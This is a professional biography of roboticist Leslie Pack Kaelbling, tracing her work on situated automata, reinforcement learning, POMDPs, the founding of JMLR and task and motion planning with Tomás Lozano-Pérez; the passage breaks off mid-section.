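# Leslie Pack Kaelbling: a professional biography

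## From philosophy at Stanford to robots at SRI and Teleos Research

Leslie Pack Kaelbling is an American roboticist who studies how a robot should decide what to do. According to *Leslie Pack Kaelbling*, her page at MIT CSAIL, the computer science and artificial intelligence laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), she is the Panasonic Professor of Computer Science and Engineering there. Her career in outline:

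| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1983 | Bachelor's degree in philosophy, Stanford University |
| By 1986, until at least August 1988 | Artificial Intelligence Center, SRI International |
| From 1989 at the latest | Teleos Research |
| 1990 | Doctorate in computer science, Stanford University |
| Until 1999 | Brown University |
| Since 1999 | MIT |

Kaelbling began working at SRI, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, and then at Teleos, a company that grew out of it, before she completed her doctorate, though short biographies often list both jobs after it. She published with her SRI colleague Stanley Rosenschein in 1986, and a conference paper from August 1988 still gives SRI as her address. By 1989 her papers came from Teleos. An Air Force contract that Teleos held from April of that year paid for part of the thesis she finished in 1990.

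These posts share the question of how much a robot should work out while it is acting and how much a designer or a training process should settle beforehand. Run-time reasoning is search or inference that the robot carries out while it acts. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. It can be a table, a circuit or a long calculation, and a thermostat has a very simple one. A world model describes how the world changes when the robot acts, such as a box sliding forward when the robot pushes it. A planner can use this model to predict the results of actions before the robot takes them.

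### From logic to a robot

Kaelbling went to high school in rural California. She told Neumann (2019), in *AI Profiles*, that she spent the summer before her last year at a National Science Foundation mathematics programme, where the students ended up learning computer science. She wrote quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, in Basic. That summer she also discovered Martin Gardner's columns in *Scientific American* and learned of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book on recursion, meaning and minds, which got her interested in AI. In *Leslie Kaelbling*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, she said the book had shown her how simple parts can combine into complex things.

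Stanford had no undergraduate degree in computer science when Kaelbling arrived, so she studied philosophy, including logic, model theory and the formal semantics of natural language, the mathematical study of how sentences get their meaning. By her estimate, slightly less than half of her graduating class in philosophy went on in computer science. She told Woods (2025), in *The Long Horizon of Robotics with MIT CSAIL Professor Leslie Kaelbling*, that her route to robotics was "mostly accidental". SRI's AI laboratory hired her when she was about to finish a master's degree in computer science, and the laboratory happened to be building a robot.

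SRI had already built a famous robot, Shakey, in a project that Kuipers dates to 1966 to 1972 in *An Introduction*. Stanford Magazine's *Stanford's Robotic History* (2014) describes Shakey as a mobile robot that sensed its surroundings through a television camera and whisker-like feelers, then planned how to complete a task. It had no arm and moved objects by driving into them. Kaelbling recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the team had painted the baseboards black so that the robot could find its place on a map by sight. Shakey could detect unexpected objects, make a new plan after seeing them, and reason about whether to stop and take a picture. SRI's *Artificial Intelligence Center* lists the A* search algorithm and the planner STRIPS among the laboratory's contributions. Kaelbling thinks everyone should still read the Shakey report for its ideas.

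By the time she arrived, Shakey stood in the corner of somebody's office, dripping hydraulic fluid into a pan. None of its builders worked on the new robot, Flakey. Her job was "to try to get this robot to do stuff". She knew nothing about control or sensors, and the group reinvented much that others already knew. She has defended this way of working, arguing that people appreciate a good solution more after finding a bad one themselves.

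### What she held against planning

Shakey's way of choosing actions had become standard in AI. The programmer describes each action by its preconditions and effects, and the robot searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. In her 1988 paper *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, Kaelbling granted that this method is general and easy to modify, but gave four reasons why it fails on a real robot. First, planning is undecidable in the general case and very slow even in simpler forms, so a robot that must respond promptly will often have no time for it. Second, the effects of actions must be known in advance. Third, a real robot's actions are tiny, closer to "set the left wheel velocity to 200" than to "go through door 4". Fourth, planners seldom allow for a robot that moves and talks at the same time.

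A year earlier, Kaelbling (1987) had argued in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems* that a robot is not reactive if it follows a plan without checking that its operations are having their intended effects, and that such a robot is suitable only for simple tasks in carefully engineered surroundings. Shakey operated in such surroundings, in rooms with painted baseboards, but the criticism that it acted blindly is only partly fair, since it did look and replan. The objection that planning takes too long is harder to answer.

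### Situated automata

Her alternative rested on a theory of Rosenschein's, who advised her at SRI. AI researchers of the time usually held that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence stating the fact, or can derive that sentence from others it stores. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, called this a very limited conception of knowledge and set another beside it, which became known as situated automata. Here knowledge is a correlation between the state of the machine and the state of the world. Writing K(*x*, *p*) for "variable *x* carries the information that *p*", the definition runs:

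K(*x*, *p*) holds in a world state *s* if *p* is true in every possible world state where *x* has the same value as in *s*.

If a bit in a robot's memory is 1 only when there is a wall within a metre, then a 1 carries the information that a wall is near. It also carries everything that follows from that, without anyone having to derive or store the consequences. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) pointed out in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* that knowledge in this sense obeys the axioms of S5, a standard logic of knowledge, even though the machine contains no formulas.

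Logic thus becomes a tool for the engineer. As Kaelbling explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast, she might use logic to prove a theorem about the behaviour of her robot "even if the robot's not using logic in its head". The time the robot needs to update the bit does not depend on how hard it would be to reason about walls in a formal language. However, the designer has to guarantee the correlation. Under the theory, a sensor that sometimes reports a wall where there is none does not carry the information at all.

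### Rex and Gapps

To build circuits based on this theory of what their states mean, Rosenschein and Kaelbling developed a language called Rex. The programmer writes a specification that resembles a program in Lisp, the usual AI language of the day, and the Rex compiler turns it into the description of a digital circuit. On every clock tick, the circuit reads the current input and its own stored state, then produces an action and a new state. Because the circuit has a fixed size, each tick takes a fixed, short time. Kaelbling reported that the state changed many times per second on SRI's robot.

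Rex was a low-level language, and she designed Gapps on top of it to program the part of the robot that selects actions. The programmer gives Gapps a top-level goal and a set of rules for reducing goals to simpler ones. There are three basic kinds of goal: do something now, achieve a condition, or maintain a condition that already holds. The compiler applies the rules until only immediate actions are left, and produces a list of conditions to test, each paired with an action to take if it is true. This list is a policy in the sense used here, and the compiler produces all of it before the robot moves.

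Take her example of a robot that needs both a hammer and a saw. The obvious approach is to compile a program for each tool and join the two. Gapps joins programs by pairing every entry of one with every entry of the other and keeping the pairs whose actions are compatible. An action has separate slots for the left wheel, the right wheel and speech, so driving and talking combine freely. But if the tools are in different rooms, the two programs demand different wheel speeds, and no compatible pair is left. The programmer therefore writes a special rule for the double goal, and the rule yields four cases:

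1. If the robot has the hammer, it keeps the hammer and goes after the saw.
2. If it has only the saw, it keeps the saw and goes after the hammer.
3. If it has neither and the hammer is closer, it goes after the hammer.
4. If it has neither and the hammer is not closer, it goes after the saw.

Other rules reduce "go after the hammer" to wheel speeds. On every tick, the finished circuit tests the conditions in order and outputs the action for the first one that is true. If somebody takes the hammer away halfway through, the first condition becomes false, and on the next tick the robot heads for whichever tool is closer. It can do this without replanning because it does not follow a plan.

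Gapps could also produce behaviour that looks much like deliberation. In another of her examples, the robot has three goals in order of priority: do not crash, get a block into room 3, and do not bother people. Normally it pushes the block. If the block is in a corner, pushing would mean hitting the wall, so no action serves all three goals. The program drops the least important goal, and the robot asks a person to move the block out of the corner. The robot then goes back to pushing. The programmer only has to state the goals, their order and the rules for each, without foreseeing that the block might end up in a corner.

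Kaelbling proved that the compiler is correct, but the guarantee is weak. Whenever a condition in the program is true, the action beside it "leads to" the goal, which for a goal of achievement means only that the action is consistent with reaching the goal eventually. A robot that circled the hammer for ever would meet this requirement at every step. She saw the problem and wrote that there seemed to be no good way to define progress towards a goal without reference to a particular domain. A program may also have no action for some situations, in which case the circuit signals an error to the programmer.

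### Two rival designs

Other researchers at SRI wanted beliefs and plans inside the robot. Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which also ran on Flakey. *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains* (Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers, 1987) described a robot with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, tested on navigation and emergency tasks in a space station scenario. The robot could start acting on a partial plan, fill in the rest later, and change its goals and intentions as the situation required. This greatly weakened the complaint that planners are slow and overcommitted.

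The best argument for PRS is that it can handle goals that nobody foresaw. A robot that holds its intentions as data can examine them, and can put one aside for another when an emergency comes up. In a Gapps circuit, the goals are built into the wiring. Kaelbling's answer was to give the robot a standing goal of following orders, with a rule for each kind of order. In *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, the final report on Teleos's Air Force contract, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990) conceded that this works only for a few limited types of goal. They proposed an alternative closer to PRS, in which the robot applies goal-reduction rules while running, with a limit on the number of steps so that it still responds in time.

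The two camps were also closer than their vocabulary suggests. Kaelbling remarked that Georgeff and Lansky's "reactive planning" was not really planning, because the robot interpreted highly conditional plans that a user had already written. Both designs relied on procedures written by people, and they differed over whether the robot should interpret those procedures as text or run them as a circuit. In her 1988 paper, Kaelbling calls Gapps very useful for navigation on SRI's robot but gives no success rates and no comparison with PRS, so the disagreement remained one of principle.

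Rodney Brooks at MIT took the opposite approach, building robots in layers with no central symbolic model of the world. Each layer handled one behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles, from sensing to movement. Kirsh (1991), a critic, accepted in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* that "a startling amount of intelligent activity" needs no reasoning or thought, but argued that there are limits to what a creature can do without concepts.

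Like Brooks, Kaelbling and Rosenschein wanted a robot that reacts at once, without doing logical inference first. They also credited his method with making the designer think about what a behaviour needs, which discourages "spurious generality". But they objected on engineering grounds that building the sensing for each behaviour separately produces a collection of very specific behaviours with little in common. They preferred one component for perception, which recovers broadly useful information, and another for action, which can use the same information for many purposes. Designers then get more from the same work because they can recombine the parts. This was an argument about a programmer's time, and they offered no experiment to support it.

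Compiling everything ahead made the program fast and put a bound on its response time, but it shifted work to the designer, who had to supply the rules and notice where simple combinations fail. The designer could avoid some of this labour by giving the compiler a world model and letting it plan for every situation in advance. In their Teleos report, Rosenschein and Kaelbling showed how Gapps could do this, using an example with three toy blocks and a horizon of two moves. Even in this small example, the resulting program did not cover arrangements that take more than two moves to put right, and they accepted that such exhaustive planning is impractical for large problems.

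Kaelbling still allowed some reasoning at run time. One of her Gapps programs sends a robot to a room by a certain time. If the robot has a plan, it takes the first step. If it has no plan and time is short, it drives toward the room. Otherwise it sits still and waits for the planner. The planner runs alongside the circuit, does a little work on each tick, and starts again if a condition its plan depends on stops being true. In the worst case the planner never finishes and the robot relies on reflexes. Kaelbling required that the robot never have to wait for an answer in an emergency. She defended leaving classical planning out of the core of Gapps with Philip Agre and David Chapman's claim that the vast majority of any agent's activity is routine.

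### Teleos Research

Chapman became a colleague at Teleos, which had its offices in Palo Alto. The report for the Air Force lists seven people: Rosenschein, the supervisor; H. Keith Nishihara, who worked on stereo vision; Jeffrey Kerr, who had written a thesis on multi-fingered hands; and Neil Hunt, Nathan Wilson, Chapman and Kaelbling. Their contract ran from April 1989 to November 1990.

The contract produced a companion to Gapps. Ruler, which Rosenschein described in a paper attached to the report, did for perception what Gapps did for action. The programmer states facts about the world and how it changes, in rules like those of the logic language Prolog, and names the conditions the robot should keep track of. The compiler then proves what each new input implies and turns the proofs into a circuit. If *u* is the new input and *v* the old state, the new state is

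*f*(*u*, *v*) = R(S(M<sub>in</sub>(*u*) ∩ M(*v*))).

M<sub>in</sub>(*u*) is what the input implies about the world, M(*v*) is what the old state implies, and ∩ combines the two. S computes what must then be true one tick later, and R encodes the result as a value the circuit can store. Rosenschein proved by induction that if the information in the inputs is always true of the world, the information in the stored state will be too.

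In his own example, a memory location holds a lower limit on the age of a man called Fred. If one source implies that Fred is at least 14 and another that he is at least 20, the circuit keeps the larger number. Given the rule that people may vote at 18, the compiler adds a comparison with 18. The robot then "knows" whether Fred is old enough to vote without handling the rule itself, which only the compiler uses.

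Ruler worked on several small examples of tracking and grouping objects. Rosenschein noted that compiling some Ruler programs could become unmanageable, but he expected this problem to lessen as programmers gained experience and the system improved. The language also had yet to be tried on real vision problems. The group tried to explain existing vision algorithms with situated automata, and came to understand the algorithms better but found no immediate way to extend them. Part of a planned robot demonstration was still unbuilt when the contract ended.

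Uncertainty caused a deeper problem. When knowledge is certain, a designer can build parts separately and combine them, because conclusions drawn from each part remain true. But a condition that is highly probable given the state of one component may be highly improbable given the states of the others. Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, worked around this by having the designer set limits on some probabilities, and they built a prototype. This gave the designer even more to specify.

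One objective of Kaelbling's part of the contract was to explore moving "the burden of developing correct programs" from the programmer to the robot, using algorithms that learn from trial and error. In this approach, called reinforcement learning, the robot receives a reward signal and has to discover which actions increase it. Her reasons were practical, and she did not think a program that learns is better in itself. Programmers often learn a great deal about a robot's sensors and motors while debugging, and it would save time if they could state only general principles and let the robot find out the rest by experiment. Even a complete hand-written program would also need rewriting for every new environment.

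Rosenschein and Kaelbling were working towards an ideal in which the programmer would describe the world and the behaviour wanted, the compiler would turn the description into fast code, and the robot would fill in the details and correct the mistakes by learning as it acted. By November 1990 they could report several new learning algorithms and a demonstration on a small mobile robot. The algorithms were the subject of Kaelbling's doctoral thesis.

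## The 1990 thesis and Brown University: learning and acting under uncertainty

Kaelbling's doctoral thesis was about robots that learn part of their own program by trial and error. According to a biographical note in Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990), she joined SRI in 1984 and left for Teleos in 1988, before finishing her dissertation. MIT Press published the dissertation as *Learning in embedded systems* (1993).

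Biographies often name Nils Nilsson, a Stanford professor who had helped build Shakey, as Kaelbling's adviser, but she said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Rosenschein "ended up being my thesis advisor". The Mathematics Genealogy Project, an online database of doctorates, lists both, with Rosenschein as her second adviser.

### The learning problem

Kaelbling used the term "embedded system" for a machine that interacts continually with a changing world. One of her papers in the Teleos report by Rosenschein and Kaelbling gives the example of a robot with two wheels and two light sensors. It can stop, go forward or backward, and turn left or right, and it can tell whether the light is brighter on the left, brighter on the right or about equal. It receives a high reward whenever the average light increases. The robot has to discover the best policy, which is to turn towards the brighter side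 and go forward when the sides are equal.

In most machine learning of the time, a teacher supplied the correct answer for each example. This robot finds out only how good its chosen action was, not how good the other four would have been. Because the rewards are noisy, it has to try each action several times. Its actions also affect which situations it meets next.

Kaelbling kept the time limit from her work on Rex and Gapps. Each step of learning had to take a fixed amount of time and memory, so a robot could not store every experience. She also wanted to judge a robot over its whole working life, with no separate training phase in which mistakes didn't count. She used what statisticians call regret, the total reward a robot loses by not following the best policy from the start.

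The best choice depends on how far ahead the robot looks. Suppose it can go round a loop on the left, which gives no reward for four steps and a reward of 6 on the fifth, or a loop on the right, which gives a reward of 1 on every step. If only the next step matters, it should go right. Over five steps, left is better, with a total of 6 against 5. A designer can also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Left is then better if the factor exceeds about 0.915.

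### Interval estimation

A robot that always repeats whatever has worked best so far can go badly wrong. If the first trial of a good action happens to fail, its success rate is zero and the robot never tries it again. Kaelbling's solution, interval estimation, is to calculate a confidence interval for each action's success rate and choose the action whose interval has the highest upper end. For an action that has succeeded in a fraction *p* of *n* trials, the upper end is

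(*p* + *z*²/2*n* + *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Statisticians know this as the Wilson bound. The number *z* sets the level of confidence, and is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

Suppose that action A has succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and action B in 1 of 2. A has the better record, but its bound is about 0.83, while B's is about 0.91 because B has been tried only twice. The robot therefore tries B. If B fails, its bound drops to about 0.79 and the robot returns to A. If A then fails, its bound falls to 0.787, just below B's 0.792, and the robot tries B again. Another failure would lower B's bound to about 0.70.

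An action can have a high bound because it is good or because the robot knows little about it, so a single rule covers both earning reward and gathering information. The rule can still settle on the wrong action. If B's true success rate is 0.9 but its trials so far were unlucky, its bound stays at 0.70 until the robot tries it again, which may never happen if another action succeeds three times in four. Wider intervals make this less likely but slow learning. For worlds that change, Kaelbling gave old evidence less weight over time, so that the interval of a neglected action grows until the robot tries it again.

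### Comparing the algorithms

Basic interval estimation keeps separate counts for every situation, so what the robot learns in one situation does not help it in a similar one. Three yes-or-no sensors produce 8 situations, six produce 64, and thirty produce over a billion.

Kaelbling's remedy was to restrict the policies the robot could learn. In a 1990 conference paper, also attached to the Teleos report, she considered rules in *k*-DNF, a form of logical expression that joins conditions with "or", each combining at most *k* facts with "and". A rule with *k* = 2 might be "act if the path is clear and the battery is full, or if the bumper is pressed and the motor is off". For *k* = 2, the computation needed for learning grows roughly with the square of the number of sensors, instead of doubling with each added sensor.

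She compared six algorithms on three artificial tasks with two possible actions. The first two tasks had three yes-or-no inputs and the third had six. After tuning each algorithm for each task, she ran it 100 times for 3,000 steps. The average reward per step was:

| Algorithm | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.675 |
| Linear network | 0.533 | 0.742 | 0.777 |
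| Linear network with an extra constant input | 0.546 | 0.746 | 0.772 |
| Multi-layer network (backpropagation) | 0.546 | 0.741 | 0.785 |
| Linear network using *k*-DNF conditions | 0.578 | 0.890 | 0.783 |
| Interval estimation using *k*-DNF conditions | 0.579 | 0.890 | 0.799 |
| Basic interval estimation | 0.583 | 0.897 | 0.787 |
| Best possible policy | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.825 |

Basic interval estimation did slightly better than the other methods on the first two tasks. On the third, where it had to learn 64 situations separately, the *k*-DNF version did better. However, *k*-DNF with *k* = 2 can express the best rule in all three tasks, so the restriction never excluded the right answer. A designer who restricts a real robot this way can't be sure of that. The comparison also disadvantaged the multi-layer network. Kaelbling noted that she might have tuned it poorly and that it was still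 improving when the runs ended.

Kaelbling also tried some of the thesis's algorithms on a small mobile robot, with mixed results. Two problems remained. Interval estimation helped little when rewards came long after the actions that produced them, and an attempt to deal with different places that look the same to the robot had only limited success. She had run into the second problem in her 1989 paper on the foundations of learning, where she showed that the chance of being in one place rather than another depends on the robot's own behaviour. She called the result "a very complex optimization problem" and left it aside. The second problem became one of her main subjects at Brown.

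### Brown University

Kaelbling joined Brown's computer science department in the early 1990s and stayed until 1999. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists five of her doctoral students there: Michael Littman (1996), Hagit Shatkay (1999), and Luis Ortiz, Leonid Peshkin and William Smart (all 2002). The last three finished after she had moved to MIT. Smart's thesis, *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots*, continued the practical side of Kaelbling's.

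She and Littman wrote a survey of the field with Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University, for readers who already knew some machine learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) covered the field's history and a broad selection of current work, including the balance between trying new actions and using familiar ones, delayed rewards, learning a world model to speed up the rest of the learning, generalising from one situation to another, and acting when the robot cannot observe the full state of the world. They concluded that many methods worked on small problems but few on large ones, and that for complex tasks the designer would have to build some knowledge or structure into the robot. Kaelbling had already done this with *k*-DNF.

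### Acting without knowing the state

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with a robot in a large office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots a turn or mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction. It may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. A Kalman filter, the usual engineering tool for tracking position, represents uncertainty as a spread around one best estimate, so it cannot represent two separate likely locations. The original version of situated automata theory could not represent uncertainty at all. Rosenschein and Irani's probabilistic version could, but it relied on the designer to set limits on the probabilities.

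Their paper treats the robot's task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The model has a set of states *s*, a set of actions *a* and a reward for each action in each state. T(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′. These parts make up an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the robot always knows its state. A POMDP adds a set of observations *o*, and O(*s*′, *a*, *o*) is the probability of observing *o* after action *a* has led to *s*′.

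Since the robot cannot see the state, it keeps a belief state *b*, which gives a probability to every state it might be in. After each action and observation, it calculates a new belief state:

*b*′(*s*′) = O(*s*′, *a*, *o*) × Σ<sub>*s*</sub> T(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) / Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*).

The sum predicts where the action has probably taken the robot. The factor O gives more weight to states that fit the observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

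For example, a robot might be in a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look alike. It is equally likely to start in any of those three. When it tries to move east, it goes east 90% of the time and west otherwise, and a wall stops it at either end. If it does not see the goal after one move, the probabilities that it is in squares 1, 2 and 4 are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move without seeing the goal, they are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly sure that it is at the east end, although it has seen nothing that distinguishes that square from the other two.

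The belief state contains everything in the robot's history that could help it predict what comes next, so a policy can choose actions from the belief state alone. The model also handles actions that change the world and actions that gather information in the same way. Asking for directions, for example, takes time but improves the belief state, and both effects enter the same calculation.

Operations researchers had developed POMDPs decades before Kaelbling worked on them. She, Littman and Cassandra described their paper partly as a summary of that earlier work for AI researchers.

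### The tiger problem

The paper's best-known example is now standard, and Sutton and Barto use it in lecture slides for their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. Opening the correct door earns a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1, and the sound comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time.

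If *b* is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 10*b* − 100(1 − *b*) on average. Each sound from the left changes the figures as follows:

| Sounds from the left | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Average value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

The second belief, for example, is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. After one sound the tiger is very probably on the left, but opening a door is still a bad bet because of the 15% risk of losing 100. Opening a door becomes a good bet after two sounds.

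Whether the robot should listen a third time depends on the discount. In a single round where later rewards count in full, listening again is worth about 7.8, compared with 6.7 for opening the door at once. If each step of delay cuts the value of a reward by a quarter, listening again is worth only about 5.2, and the robot should open the door. The rewards, discount and probabilities determine when to stop listening, so nobody has to write a separate rule for it.

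A sound from the left and a sound from the right cancel out, so the robot only has to remember how many more it has heard from one side than from the other. Kaelbling and colleagues showed that a planner can sometimes reduce the solution of a POMDP to a small controller like this with fixed memory. Their method does all the planning before the robot acts. At run time the controller needs no more calculation than one of Kaelbling's Gapps circuits, but it can gather information without a programmer specifying when.

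Planning takes a lot of computation. A plan for several steps is a tree that gives a first action, then a further action for each possible observation, and so on. With three actions and two observations, the tiger problem has 3 plans of one step, 27 of two, 2,187 of three and more than 14 million of four. Most of them are useless, because for every belief state some other plan is at least as good. The paper's new method, the witness algorithm, avoids listing them all by looking for a belief state where another plan would do better than any found so far. It adds the best plan for that belief state and repeats the search until no such belief state remains. In experiments it was faster than earlier methods over a wide range of problem sizes, but on some problems it still takes exponential time. It also needs a list of every state, which is a serious limitation for a robot in a building full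 of movable objects.

### Robot navigation and the charge of intractability

Researchers already used probabilities to track a robot's position in a building, but few had studied how the robot should then choose its actions. In *Acting under Uncertainty*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien (1996) set out the optimal solution as a POMDP. Computing that solution is intractable in general, so they compared simpler strategies in simulation and on a robot.

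The simplest shortcut is to pick the most probable state and act as if it were certain. In the tiger problem, a robot that did this would open a door after one sound and lose 6.5 on average. The shortcut works better where mistakes do little harm and information arrives without the robot having to seek it. Kaelbling's example on the podcast was a self-driving car whose laser sensors run all the time, so it never has to decide whether to look. A human driver has to decide whether to take their eyes off the road ahead to glance over their shoulder.

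Many researchers avoid POMDPs because they are intractable. Computer scientists believe that finding the best plan, even for a limited number of steps, is harder than solving NP-complete problems. With no limit on steps, the problem can be undecidable. Kaelbling calls the objection "a very funny thing to say", because "the problem you have to solve is the problem you have to solve". Ignoring a robot's uncertainty does not remove it. She prefers to state the full problem and then make approximations in the model and the algorithm until a computer can handle it in reasonable time.

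In 1988 she had given undecidability as one reason to keep classical planning out of the core of a robot's program. Her view had changed considerably by the time of her reply about POMDPs, in which she accepts the undecidable problem and gives up only on solving it exactly. The reply is a convincing defence of the model, but it does not show that approximations based on a POMDP work better than methods designed without one. That has to be tested in experiments with particular robots. Kaelbling admits that theory offers little help here. She describes her interest as "doing a very bad job of very big problems", and wishes she had a formal way to predict what such an algorithm will achieve.

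### Awards

In 1997 Kaelbling won the Computers and Thought Award, which the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) gives to outstanding young researchers. She received it for her use of reinforcement learning in embedded control systems and her programming tools for robot navigation. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) elected her a fellow in 2000, the only fellowship listed on her MIT CSAIL page.

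## MIT since 1999: an open journal and a research group with Tomás Lozano-Pérez

Kaelbling moved from Brown to MIT in 1999. By 2001 she was associate director of its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, under Rodney Brooks, whose way of building robots she and Rosenschein had once criticised. She was trying to teach a robot called Erik the Red to see and to find its way through hallways. She also edited the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), a new journal that was free to read online.

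### The quarrel with Kluwer

Kaelbling was on the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, then the field's leading journal, which belonged to the Dutch publisher Kluwer. She said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the editors complained to Kluwer every year about the price to libraries and the limits on what authors could do with their papers, and that Kluwer would "always sympathize, but not do anything". A subscription cost institutions $1,050 a year. Nicholas Thompson reported in the Boston Globe in November 2001 that authors waited up to a year to see their work in print and could not put it on their personal web pages.

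The editors asked for lower prices and free online access. According to the *Free Online Scholarship Newsletter* (2001), which interviewed Kaelbling that October, Kluwer cut the price for individuals to $120 but refused the other requests. She resigned and made a deal with MIT Press. JMLR would charge neither readers nor authors, put papers online as soon as they were ready, and leave the copyright with the authors. MIT Press would sell a printed edition and keep the proceeds. JMLR followed the model of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, which had worked this way for several years. Kaelbling had wanted to try something completely different, but she thought the field needed a traditional journal of record, so she kept everything else conventional. The website opened in June 2000.

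She then invited the whole board of *Machine Learning* to join her. In *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*, Michael Jordan (2001) circulated a letter announcing that forty members had resigned, including Kaelbling, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. They argued that authors received none of the journal's revenue and should at least get the widest possible readership, but that the fees shut out researchers who could not pay.

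The letter does not give the size of the board. Kaelbling later recalled that "probably 75%" had resigned. Thompson put the share at about two-thirds, and Robert Holte, the executive editor, who stayed, said about a third had not resigned. Two-thirds is probably right, since both men gave their figures within weeks of the letter, and that share implies a board of about 60.

Holte (2001), in *Response to Machine Learning journal board resignation*, replied that the papers were already accessible to everyone. Authors could post them on their own websites, and Kluwer's site offered them for free between acceptance and print publication. He saw room for two good journals. Kluwer (2001) confirmed the policy a few days later and added that revenue from established journals helped pay for new ones. But the Free Online Scholarship Newsletter reported in its next issue that Kluwer had told Holte about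 the change only on 11 October, three days after the date of the letter.

Kaelbling agreed that the new policy was very reasonable. She said she would not have resigned or started JMLR if *Machine Learning* had earlier let authors post their papers. She evidently cared less about the price than about whether people could read the work.

### A journal run by volunteers

Holte objected that JMLR had no track record and could not yet call itself the field's flagship. Shai Ben-David, another editor who stayed, worried about its standards because, in an online journal with no page limit, "there's always a temptation to accept rather than reject". Kaelbling answered that it was "the same people doing the same work". JMLR soon ranked first of 74 artificial intelligence journals in the citation rankings for 2002. Its acceptance rate fell from 33% in 2007 to 17% in 2021, according to *Retrospectives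 from 20 Years of JMLR* (Pedregosa, Maharaj and colleagues, 2022). Acceptance rates are only a rough guide to quality, but these give no sign that the journal lowered its standards.

Some people told Kaelbling that nobody could run a journal this way, and suspected fraud. She recalled that the journal cost a couple of hundred dollars a year. Shieber (2012), in *An efficient journal*, estimated the direct costs at less than $10,000 for the almost 1,000 articles published since its founding. Shieber had inside knowledge because he owned the small firm that took over the printed edition after MIT Press lost money on it. Kaelbling then corrected the figure for outside donations from $7,000 to $3,500, which lowered the estimate to about $6.50 an article.

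JMLR's biggest expense was a tax accountant. Kaelbling paid for the domain name and the original incorporation herself, and MIT provided the web server. She lost track of the paperwork, so the journal had to apply to have its non-profit status reinstated. Kent Anderson, a publisher of scholarly journals, took this as proof that JMLR was badly run. Kaelbling called it "minor incompetence on my part" and denied that it reflected on the journal as a whole.

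These sums exclude almost all the labour. In JMLR's first year, the editors spent about 600 hours on 150 submissions, or four hours on each. In 2021 the journal published 290 papers and relied on 1,938 active reviewers and 133 action editors, who choose the reviewers and make the decisions. Only a part-time editorial assistant was paid. The median wait for a first round of reviews had reached 187 days, although JMLR had promised in 2000 to return reviews within six weeks. Free publication depended on experts giving their time, and the time available grew more slowly than the field.

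Kaelbling doubts that every discipline could copy the journal's model. Computer scientists already typeset their own papers and have students who can build a website in an afternoon. She handed the editorship to Lawrence Saul, who took full charge in 2009. When Neumann asked about her proudest professional achievement, she answered, "Starting JMLR, I guess", and added that it had not been very hard.

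### Lozano-Pérez and the geometry of movement

Working with Tomás Lozano-Pérez took Kaelbling's research at MIT in a new direction. He earned all three of his degrees at MIT and, according to MIT CSAIL's *Tomás Lozano-Pérez elected to the National Academy of Engineering*, introduced the idea of configuration space to robot motion planning in 1977. Each point in this space is one possible configuration, a complete description of the robot's position, such as the angles of all its joints. The planner marks the points at which the robot would hit something. It can then plan a path for a single point through the unmarked region, which is simpler than planning how to move a complicated body among obstacles.

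A round robot with a radius of 20 centimetres, for example, can drive down a corridor one metre wide if its centre stays at least 20 centimetres from each wall. The planner can therefore treat the robot as a point in a corridor 60 centimetres wide. For an arm with six joints, the point moves in a six-dimensional space, which is much harder to search.

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez lead the Learning and Intelligent Systems group. They were collaborating by 2010, when they published a paper with Robert Platt and Russ Tedrake on planning over belief states, which Kaelbling had used at Brown. To keep the calculation manageable, the robot plans as if each observation will be the most likely one. A robot that works in a kitchen has to plan its movements, choose actions and handle uncertainty. Lozano-Pérez brought long experience with the geometry of movement, and Kaelbling brought methods for the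 other two.

### Planning in the now

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a cupboard shelf, but a box is blocking the way. A planner that ignores geometry will produce the plan "pick up the cup, put it on the shelf", and the arm will hit the box. A motion planner will search for a path past the box and find none, because it can't plan to move other objects. Task and motion planning combines the two, choosing both the sequence of steps and the movements that carry them out.

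Working out every movement in advance takes a great deal of search. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2011), in *Hierarchical Task and Motion Planning in the Now*, therefore let the robot start acting while most of its plan is still vague. In the cupboard example, their method works like this:

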